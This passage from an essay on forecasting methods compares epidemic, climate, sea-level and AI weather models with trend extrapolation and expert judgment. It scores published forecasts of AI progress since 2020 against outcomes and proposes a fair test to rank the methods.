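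Mechanistic models of COVID-19 overtook the others at four or five weeks, but that point depended on how fast the disease spread, how long people took to die and how quickly the public reacted, so it cannot be converted into a number of months or years for AI. AI forecasters also cannot find their own crossover point in the same way. Epidemics recur, and the Hub could compare forecasts from 57 places every week, whereas AI progress has happened once, with only a few dozen leading models to track it. Rahmandad and colleagues warn that even dozens of data points can mislead, and that reliable comparisons need thousands.

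Researchers also understand the mechanisms of epidemics better than those of AI research, where the central feedback is uncertain. Doctors can measure how long an infected person stays infectious, and the SIR equations had been used for decades before 2020, somewhat like the physical laws that climate scientists apply to unprecedented conditions. Mechanistic forecasts still failed badly in Sweden because researchers poorly understood one part of the system, human behaviour.

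Epidemics also slow their own growth, because rising deaths make people careful and each infection leaves fewer people to infect. This is why a constant forecast did well and why errors at 20 weeks were only a few times larger than at one week. If AI speeds up AI research, progress may instead reinforce itself, and a small error in estimating the strength of that effect would grow with time. Long-range AI forecasts may therefore require wider intervals than those based on the epidemic record alone.

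## Physical and statistical models of climate and weather

Climate projections reach decades further ahead than epidemic forecasts, and they concern conditions that no thermometer has recorded. Measurements have covered enough of the globe to give a worldwide average since about 1850, and the planet has warmed by about 1.5°C since then. A curve fitted to those years contains no data about a world that is 3°C warmer. Climate scientists therefore rely on physical laws that hold at any temperature, above all the conservation of energy. When carbon dioxide keeps heat from escaping to space, that energy has to warm the air, the land, the ice or, mostly, the sea. In its simplest form:

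C × dT/dt = F − λT

T is the warming, and C is the heat needed to warm the surface and upper ocean by one degree. F is the *forcing*, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add, in watts per square metre. λ is the extra heat that Earth radiates to space for each degree of warming. Warming stops when λT equals F. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so if λ is 1.2, the planet eventually warms by 3.7 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.1°C. The *equilibrium climate sensitivity* is this long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

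The equation's form follows from conservation of energy, but the value of λ depends on how clouds, water vapour and ice respond to warming. Large climate models divide the atmosphere and ocean into boxes, apply the conservation laws to each box, and approximate anything smaller than a box, including most clouds. Government policy does not change how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, so the Lucas critique applies only to future emissions, which modellers usually supply as scenarios.

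### How past projections turned out

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the warming that followed up to 2017. Ten matched the observations, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little. A projection counted as a match if the 95% interval for its difference from observations included zero, so a projection for a short, noisy period could match quite easily.

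A projection can miss because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because the modeller assumed the wrong emissions. To separate the two without rerunning the old models, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of forcing in each projection with the observed ratio. On this measure, which corrects for wrong emissions assumptions, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

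The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA and his colleagues published in 1988. Their middle scenario, which they thought perhaps the most plausible, projected 54% too much warming. Its forcing rose 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because they overestimated future methane and halocarbons (industrial gases such as refrigerants). That error accounts for a little over half of the excess warming. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model also produced about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within measurement uncertainty.

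The table gives skill scores for four projections. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the projection did no better than assuming no change. The last row comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

| Projection | Skill for warming over time | Skill for warming per unit of forcing | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
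| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 | two errors that cancelled |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 | sensitivity too low, forcing also wrong |
| Hansen and colleagues, middle scenario, 1988 | 0.48 | 0.79 | forcing too high |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 | forcing too high |

Mitchell's projection had one of the best temperature scores of the 17 because two errors offset each other. Like several other models of the 1970s, it left out the delay in atmospheric warming that the ocean causes, so it warmed too much for a given forcing. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so its forcing was too low. Anyone who checked only the temperature would have trusted this model more than Hansen's, which had better physics.

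A modeller can fix a wrong input by replacing a number, but a wrong mechanism will give wrong answers even when every input is right. The biological anchors model's low rate of algorithmic progress was a wrong input. The distinction, however, depends on what the modeller leaves outside the model. Models of automated research calculate the rate of algorithmic progress, so the same error in one of them would be a fault in the mechanism. The distinction is also little help to someone who had to act on the forecast, because a coastal planner in 1988 needed to know the temperature rather than the ratio.

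The early projections correctly predicted warming, whereas extending the recent trend would have predicted cooling, because scientists in 1970 believed that the world had been cooling for some decades. From about 1990 the models had less of an advantage over extrapolation, since warming since 1970 has been close to linear and extending that trend would also have worked fairly well. Hausfather and colleagues tested the models only against an assumption of no change, which is a weak baseline.

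### The dispute over sea-level rise

Physical models did less well on sea level. Process-based models add up the rise from each cause, such as the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers and ice sheets. In 2007 the IPCC used them to project a rise of 18 to 59 cm from 1990 to the 2090s, plus an unspecified amount from changes in the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets that the models could not yet represent.

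Rahmstorf (2010), in *A new view on sea level rise*, describes the alternative, which researchers call semi-empirical. It assumes that sea level rises at a rate proportional to the amount of warming:

dH/dt = a × (T − T₀)

The formula assumes that sea level rises at a rate proportional to how far the temperature is above T₀, the temperature at which sea level would be steady. Modellers estimate the constant of proportionality, a, from past records, and Stefan Rahmstorf's 2007 fit put it at 3.4 mm a year for each degree. If the temperature climbs steadily from 1°C to 4°C above T₀ over a century, it averages 2.5°C above T₀, so the sea rises by an average of 2.5 × 3.4 = 8.5 mm a year, or 85 cm in total. *Sea level rise projections for current generation CGCMs* (Horton, Herweijer and colleagues, 2008) applied the formula to temperatures from the climate models in the 2007 IPCC report and got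 a wider range than the IPCC's, especially at the high end.

Supporters of the formula argued that measured sea level includes the response of the ice, whether or not anyone can explain it. They could also point out that process-based models had failed to reproduce the rise that had already happened. Those models later improved, but RealClimate (2013), a blog by climate scientists, noted that they still tended to underestimate it. Critics replied that the formula was a curve fitted to about one degree of warming and extrapolated far beyond it. During that warming, most of the rise came from expanding water and mountain glaciers. Mountain glaciers will eventually run short of ice to melt, and the ice sheets may respond differently, so the coefficient a may not stay constant.

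The IPCC sided with the critics in its 2013 report. Yale Climate Connections (2013) quotes the report as saying that many semi-empirical projections were higher than process-based ones, by up to a factor of two, and that the IPCC had low confidence in them because scientists did not agree on whether they were reliable. But the same report included faster ice flow in its process-based models, and its likely range for the highest emissions rose to 52–98 cm by 2100. A special report in 2019 raised the top of that range to 110 cm because of ice loss from Antarctica. Meanwhile, researchers refitted semi-empirical models to much longer records of sea level, and the two methods then gave nearly the same projections.

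Researchers have not settled how much ice sheets could raise sea level in the worst case. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. In that model, Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. Later studies, including DeConto's own, gave much lower figures. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely range of 63–101 cm for total sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions, but did not rule out a rise approaching two metres, because scientists understand these ice-sheet processes poorly.

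The fitted formula was therefore useful as a warning that the process-based models of 2007 had left out something large, although it did not reveal what was missing. It also could not settle the worst case, because the record behind it contains no ice-sheet collapse. Researchers quoted in Global Climate Forum's *IPCC sea-level rise scenarios not fit for purpose for high-risk coastal areas* argue that planners of high-risk coasts should consider both kinds of model, along with physical limits on the ice and evidence from the distant past.

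### Hot models and weighting by observations

Physical models can also get worse on an important measure while improving on others. Of the CMIP6 climate models, which the IPCC used in 2021, 27% had a higher climate sensitivity (the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide) than any model in the previous generation, and 18% had a sensitivity above 5°C. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) explains that many of these hot models reproduced the past century's temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also did poorly. A large 2020 review that combined historical measurements, evidence from past climates and studies of individual processes found that the sensitivity was likely between 2.6°C and 4.1°C.

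Earlier IPCC reports had mostly given every model equal weight, which critics called model democracy. In 2021 the IPCC used three studies that gave more weight to models that agreed with observed warming. It averaged their results and combined them with a much simpler climate model, set to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. This lowered the projected temperature in 2100 by 0.2°C to 0.7°C compared with the unweighted average of the models, depending on the emissions scenario. RealClimate (2021) welcomed the change, but objected to the impression that the new models all overestimate warming or that they had distorted the report's projections.

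The IPCC published its weighted results only for global temperature and sea level, so researchers studying droughts or crops still had to choose among the raw models. A Carbon Brief article suggests keeping only models that warm by between 1.4°C and 2.2°C by the time steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled. This discards about 40% of the models and closely reproduces the IPCC's projections. The article still suggests using the hot models to study unlikely but severe outcomes.

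*How to judge a model beauty contest?* accepts this screen as a stopgap but warns that if statistics determine the global average, the physical models only add regional detail, and that nobody has explained why some of them warm too much. This is a good objection, but it isn't a reason to go back to weighting the models equally, because observed warming is evidence about λ and ignoring it would make the projections worse. The AI Futures Project similarly discarded simulations that did not match METR's estimate of AI's effect on research. However, it had only that one disputed number to check against, whereas the climate scientists had more than a century of temperatures and an ice age.

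### Errors that models share

Giving every climate model equal weight has another weakness, because climate centres borrow code from one another and approximate clouds in similar ways. Carbon Brief reports clear evidence that their models are not independent. As with pooled expert forecasts, averaging does not remove shared errors. Related models also produce more similar results, so their projections look more certain than they should.

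Five of the 1970s projections, for example, assumed that the atmosphere warms without delay, and all five were at the high end for warming per unit of forcing. Comparing them with one another would not have revealed the error, because it only showed up against measurements that did not yet exist. Models of AI progress that take their parameters from each other have the same problem, and there is less data to expose it.

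### Weather models that learn from data

Physical models have so far had the better case wherever conditions are new, but weather forecasting has recently become the strongest case for statistical models. AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather that European forecasters made by fitting a physical model to observations. A typical AI model takes the present state of the atmosphere, predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later, then repeats the step. Most contain no equations of motion, yet several now match or beat the best physical models on standard tests.

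In the 2026 hurricane season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available model up to 6 September, according to Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model can provide up to an extra day of warning. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that in October conventional models first predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore in the Panhandle, near Destin.

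According to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year. It formed on 7 October, so every hurricane in Lowry's figures was a Pacific one. The Pacific season was the most energetic on record, however, and the model beat the official track forecasts at most lead times for the second year in a row.

The AI models were less successful at forecasting storm intensity than storm tracks. DeepMind's model only matched the official intensity forecasts, and the best results came from a method that combines several models and corrects their biases. The European weather centre's AI model had predicted tracks well the year before, but on intensity it did worse than a simple historical average. In August the centre introduced a statistical correction that would have cut those errors to a third in 2025. Lowry adds that human forecasters change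 their predictions more gradually than models do. This makes their forecasts somewhat less accurate but helps officials who have to decide on an evacuation.

### Storms and heat beyond the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model that has learned from weaker storms can forecast stronger ones. They retrained a model called FourCastNet after removing every sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 to 5, then gave it 20 real Category 5 storms to forecast. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The lowest tropical pressure left in the training data was 988 hectopascals, and the retrained model's storms barely went below 980, while the real ones fell below 970. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the training data, the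 model weakened it.

As a control, Sun and colleagues kept the strong storms and removed the same number of samples at random, and that version did fairly well. The version trained without strong storms was as accurate as the others on ordinary weather around the world, so a standard accuracy score would not have revealed its failure. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast some there because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

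Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found a similar weakness in real forecasts (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, 2026). They tested leading AI models on local records for heat, cold and wind, including more than 160,000 heat records in 2020 by Physics World's count. The European centre's physical model did better, and the AI models fell further short when records were broken by larger margins. Zhang compared this to an "implicit ceiling" at the values already observed, which models built on physical laws do not have (quoted in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*).

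In October 2026, two groups argued that the comparison had been unfair. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out that those AI models had learned to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve centred on 38°C, with a standard deviation of 2°C. A perfect forecast of the average is 38°C. Days that turn out hotter than 40°C average about 41°C, so the forecast is about 3°C too low on those days. On days hotter than 42°C, it is almost 5°C too low on average. So errors that grow with the size of the record don't prove that there is a ceiling.

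Both groups instead tested AI models that produce many possible outcomes, and compared them with the European centre's physical ensemble. For heat records in 2022, all four of Van Velthoven and colleagues' AI models scored 18% to 34% better than the ensemble two days ahead and 2% to 10% better ten days ahead. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for two AI models. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's share of missed records to between 9% and 16%, so its misses came largely from biases that forecasters know how to remove. The AI models still scored better after this correction on measures that also penalise false alarms.

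These results seriously weaken the claim that AI models cannot forecast a record, but they are less impressive for the most extreme events. Only 28 cases went far beyond the old heat records, and for one leading model, nearly all the improvement on records came from fewer false alarms. Three of the four AI models also did better on wind records, although two of them were no longer better for the most extreme winds ten days ahead. The temperature rankings could reverse when Van Velthoven and colleagues changed only the dataset they treated as the truth.

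AI models may also share errors through their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepMind's newer model located about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 more accurately than the physical ensemble did. Both AI models in the comparison still underestimated peak winds, producing strengths close to those in ERA5, which are also too low. Further training on better data had not removed the bias from either model.

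The studies are easier to reconcile if we separate events that are new to one place from events that are new to the whole training set. A heat record in one town may resemble weather in the training data from another town, just as an Atlantic storm resembles a Pacific one. FourCastNet failed when nothing similar existed anywhere in its training data. The climate of 2100 is more like the events FourCastNet failed on, because no region today shows how the whole planet behaves at twice the carbon dioxide of 1850. The success of AI weather models is therefore good evidence for learning from data where examples are plentiful, but much weaker evidence for extrapolating a trend through a few dozen AI models.

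### Whether AI forecasting has a conservation law

Some limits on AI progress are as firm as any in climate science. A company cannot train a model with more computation than its chips can perform in the time available, and the chips cannot use more electricity than the grid supplies. Forecasters can use these limits to reject scenarios in which computing power grows faster than factories can make chips. But the limits restrict only the inputs. AI forecasts are about what models can do, and two models trained with the same computation can differ greatly in that respect.

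Scaling laws come closer, since they have held over many orders of magnitude, but they are fitted curves, more like the sea-level formula than the conservation of energy. Their constants change with the training data and the design of the network. They are best at predicting a model's error in guessing the next word, which is very different from its ability to run a research project.

A real equivalent would need a quantity that researchers can measure in the same way before and after a change of method. Training computation, for example, became a much less useful guide to capability when companies began to let models reason for longer before answering. The equivalent would also need a reason to expect it to hold, such as a proof of how much any learning method can gain from a given amount of data and computation. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind, but most are too loose to be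 useful for forecasting what a practical system will do.

Researchers could test a candidate law the way Sun and colleagues tested FourCastNet. They would fit it only to AI models from before reasoning models arrived in 2024, or only to small models, and then predict the abilities of the models they had left out. A law that passed would deserve more trust outside the range of its data than a time-horizon trend does, particularly if it also predicted the next change of method.

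Even so, a law about learning would probably not give forecasters the most important number, which is the strength of the feedback between AI and AI research. Climate science has a similar gap. The conservation of energy has never been in doubt, yet after more than 40 years of work the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity still runs from 2.5°C to 4°C, because the feedback parameter λ depends on clouds. Climate scientists narrowed their range partly by studying ice ages, but AI forecasters have no earlier episode of automated research to study.

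## How each method has done on AI since 2020

Forecasters have made enough predictions about AI since 2020 to compare some of them with events. A prediction can put an event too early or too late, by a little or a lot. Its stated confidence can also be wrong, as when someone gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each and eight of them happen. Most of the resolved forecasts of AI abilities predicted them too late, a few by decades. Forecasts of how society would use AI and react to it missed in both directions.

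### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, the monthly panel of experts and superforecasters, which Todd joined in August 2025. FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Annualised revenue is the current rate of revenue expressed per year.

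| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
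| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect |

Todd forecast better AI performance on the two benchmarks than most of the panel did, but these forecasts were still far too low. Other forecasts by Todd did better. The forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 looked on track in October, while the forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may turn out too high.

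Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. The wait could therefore be three times as long as they expected, but an error of up to a year is small compared with some of the other errors.

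Todd chose the questions and had already made forecasts on most of them. Half of the rows in the table concern tests of mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. Including more questions about jobs, productivity or public services would probably have shown a smaller underestimate, because most forecasters correctly expected little change in those areas.

### Mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven 21 months after the survey.

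In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. By January 2026 AI was solving open problems from the long list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the ones it solved as low-hanging fruit, and one turned out to be an exercise from a 2012 Chinese selection test.

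*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts what followed. In May OpenAI's AI resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem that a language model resolved. In September it solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and in October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

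Forecasts made closer to these events were also too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the median expert's chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, as 60% by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. According to Williams, even after the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few who expected progress like this. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

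Some of the error may come from researchers considering how AI would do on a typical open problem, when the survey question was about the first major problem AI would solve anywhere. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open problems that its organisers had selected in advance, with a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four systems solved none. A researcher who expected AI to struggle with a typical open problem in 2026 would therefore have been right. But a system that fails 97% of the time still has an 87% chance of at least one success in 68 independent attempts.

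A question's wording can also hide a forecasting error. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's proof does not meet these requirements, so someone who expected no such mathematics for a decade could still score well.

### The 2022 tournament and a survey about 2025

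Questions that someone else set years earlier are a better test of human judgment. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants gave to four AI results that later happened. Among AI benchmarks, MATH contains contest problems, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

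| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How badly these forecasts missed depends on how closely the four results are connected. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' numbers one in 500. But general progress in language models contributed to all four. If they were as closely connected as the forecasts allow, the chance would equal the lowest probability each group gave to any one result, about one in 43 for superforecasters and one in 12 for experts. The experts did better under either assumption, though both groups were too confident that progress would be slow.

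The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so their error on AI does not come from a general habit of underrating new technology. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

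Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the trend algorithm. These results are the most direct comparison of judgment and extrapolation in the record of AI forecasting, although most of the 38 questions were not about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

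A survey of 421 people had better results. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected their predictions between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The respondents were mostly junior, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
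| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

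These respondents forecast a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd, eight months later, forecast for the end of 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. Both groups relied on judgment, so the difference comes from who was forecasting. The respondents were unusually bullish, but they still underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. Epoch AI calculates that threefold growth, the top of the range many respondents used, would still have given only $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

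### AI 2027 against events

Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* gives dated numbers, so readers can compare its predicted pace with actual progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

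The measures differed widely:

- **Revenue** was ahead. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, against a prediction of $18 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion, while the scenario had expected $38 billion for the largest company.
- **Company valuation** was behind in 2025. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, four months after the scenario's date. In a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders thought it was about on track.
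- **SWE-bench Verified** was far behind. The scenario expected a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5%.
- **Time horizons** at 80% success were at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central model run, but only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous graph it had circulated.
- **Coding uplift** was behind, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. The AI Futures Project suggests that this makes the grade arguably too harsh, since uplift did rise during the year.

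In August the AI Futures Project said its largest quantitative error was in forecasting public concern about AI. In its scenario, China's government also consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen.

The 65% figure averages over categories of measure. Averaging over individual predictions instead would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in February. In August the group dropped older predictions, including those for the mid-2025 benchmarks, where SWE-bench had done so badly. Some of the rise since February may therefore come from the change in the list. The group also graded its own predictions, though it published the full set.

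The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, but it was much closer to what happened than forecasts of little change. It followed the path its authors considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts, so its errors do not show that they were overconfident.

### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 bold public predictions about AI. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only one of those had come true, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. The four that failed were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

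Company leaders made three of those four failed predictions, yet Todd considers such leaders only slightly too optimistic. The two assessments use different standards. In the ledger, a prediction is a miss if the event hasn't happened by the deadline, whether it comes a year late or never, while Todd considers how late it came. The ledger is also a selection of the most prominent claims, which are likely to be the most extreme.

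In 2021, before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo described how AI might develop until 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* finds most of it strikingly accurate. But AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China almost two years earlier than he predicted, while the rise in AI propaganda he expected had not happened.

Whether a forecast looks right can depend on when it is graded. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay series in 2024 that sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged that revenue was well behind this. By July 2026, according to Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $100 billion.

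Apart from SWE-bench, most of these overestimates concern what people would do with AI or how they would react to it. Capability can improve without hospitals changing their staffing or voters changing their minds. Revenue is the main exception, since it depends on what customers do but grew faster than almost anyone expected.

### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Todd blames the slow forecasts partly on splitting the difference between two trends. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's numbers fell about halfway between the old pace and the new one. Time horizons fit this explanation well. In November 2025 the best 80% horizon was about 32 minutes. By the end of 2026 it would reach a little over two hours if it doubled every 196 days, as in METR's trend since 2019, or more than 12 hours if it doubled every 89 days, as in the trend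 since 2024. Using the average of the two doubling times gives just under four hours, close to the three that most forecasters expected.

Splitting the difference between the two trends was reasonable at the time, and forecasting contests have generally rewarded people who flatten their trends. But that explains only part of the forecast error. Reaching three hours by April took two and a half doublings in about five months, faster than either trend, although measurements of single models are noisy.

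Todd also admits to having read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, the next comparable step from 10% is to about 20%, not to 12%. This holds only for low scores, since no score can double from 60%. A more general version uses the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), and assumes that they grow by a constant factor each year. FrontierMath allows a test. The best score was 2% at the end of 2024, until OpenAI announced 24% for its model o3 that December, and it was 40.7% a year later. Extending the rise over 2025 by nine months gives these forecasts for September 2026:

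| Score at the end of 2024 | Straight line through the scores | Constant growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, with o3 | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%. Using the right scale removes most of the error with the lower starting point but hardly helps with the higher one, because progress over the rest of 2025 looked slow after o3's result. The scale contributed to the error, but the choice of starting point mattered more.

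Forecasters may also have underestimated the pace of progress because they left out the effect of AI on AI research. This cannot explain the early misses, because METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to after October 2025, and the benchmark results in the 2022 tournament and the Olympiad medal had all come by July 2025. The biological anchors model's rate of algorithmic progress was also too low well before AI did much research. This effect may explain part of the surprise in 2026, if METR is right about the cause. But the AI Futures Model included it and still did not predict so much acceleration.

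Todd gives a different reason for mathematics, having expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. That was a belief about how AI works, and neither a better scale nor a longer trend would have corrected it.

### Why the record does not rank the methods

Extrapolating recent trends looks like the best method so far. A simple trend matched or beat people in the 2022 tournament, and METR's trends fitted to data since 2023 and since 2024 came closer to the time horizons of late 2026 than its trend since 2019 did. Extrapolation also worked for AI's skill at forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027, and the institute reported probable parity in July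 2026. Expert judgment usually predicted progress that was too slow. Mechanistic models erred in both directions. The biological anchors model assumed algorithms would improve too slowly, while the original model behind *AI 2027* predicted progress that its authors later judged too fast, and its replacement soon looked too slow.

But nearly all of this evidence comes from one period in which progress sped up. Any method that leaned towards early dates would have done well, for good reasons or bad ones. The questions also overlap. If the errors on n questions have a correlation of ρ with one another, they contain as much information as this number of independent questions:

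n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between questions is 0.5, a hundred questions give about as much information as two independent ones. The true correlation may well be that high, because scores in mathematics, programming and computer use all rise when companies release a better model.

Most forecasts also mix methods. Todd's time-horizon forecast began with a trend and used judgment to choose the pace. *AI 2027* combined a model, extrapolation and its authors' opinions. When such a forecast succeeds, nobody can tell which method made it accurate. Almost no purely mechanistic forecasts have resolved, because most give dates for milestones that nobody has reached.

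### A test that could rank them

In a fair test, the organisers would draw questions by a fixed rule from many published measures, including ones that seldom change, so that nobody could pick questions that suit a particular method. All entrants would forecast on the same day from the same information, at lead times from three months to five years, and give full probability distributions. The extrapolators would state their fitting period and scale in advance. The modellers would freeze their code and submit its raw output, with any hand-adjusted forecast as a separate entry. The human forecasters would answer before seeing the other entries. A no-change forecast and a plain trend would serve as baselines.

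Mechanistic models would have to predict something measurable. The AI Futures Model can already do this because it converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kwa's model would need an extra step, since nobody publishes the share of research tasks that AI can do. Organisers could score all entries as ForecastBench does, with Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, so that they can compare teams that answer different questions.

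The length of the test would matter more than the number of questions. Results from a thousand questions about 2027 would mostly reflect whether AI progress was fast that year, while new questions every quarter for five years would show which methods detect a change of pace. The test would also need to include at least one slowdown, because a method that always predicts the fastest plausible progress will keep scoring best until progress slows.

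## From forecasts of capability to estimates of harm

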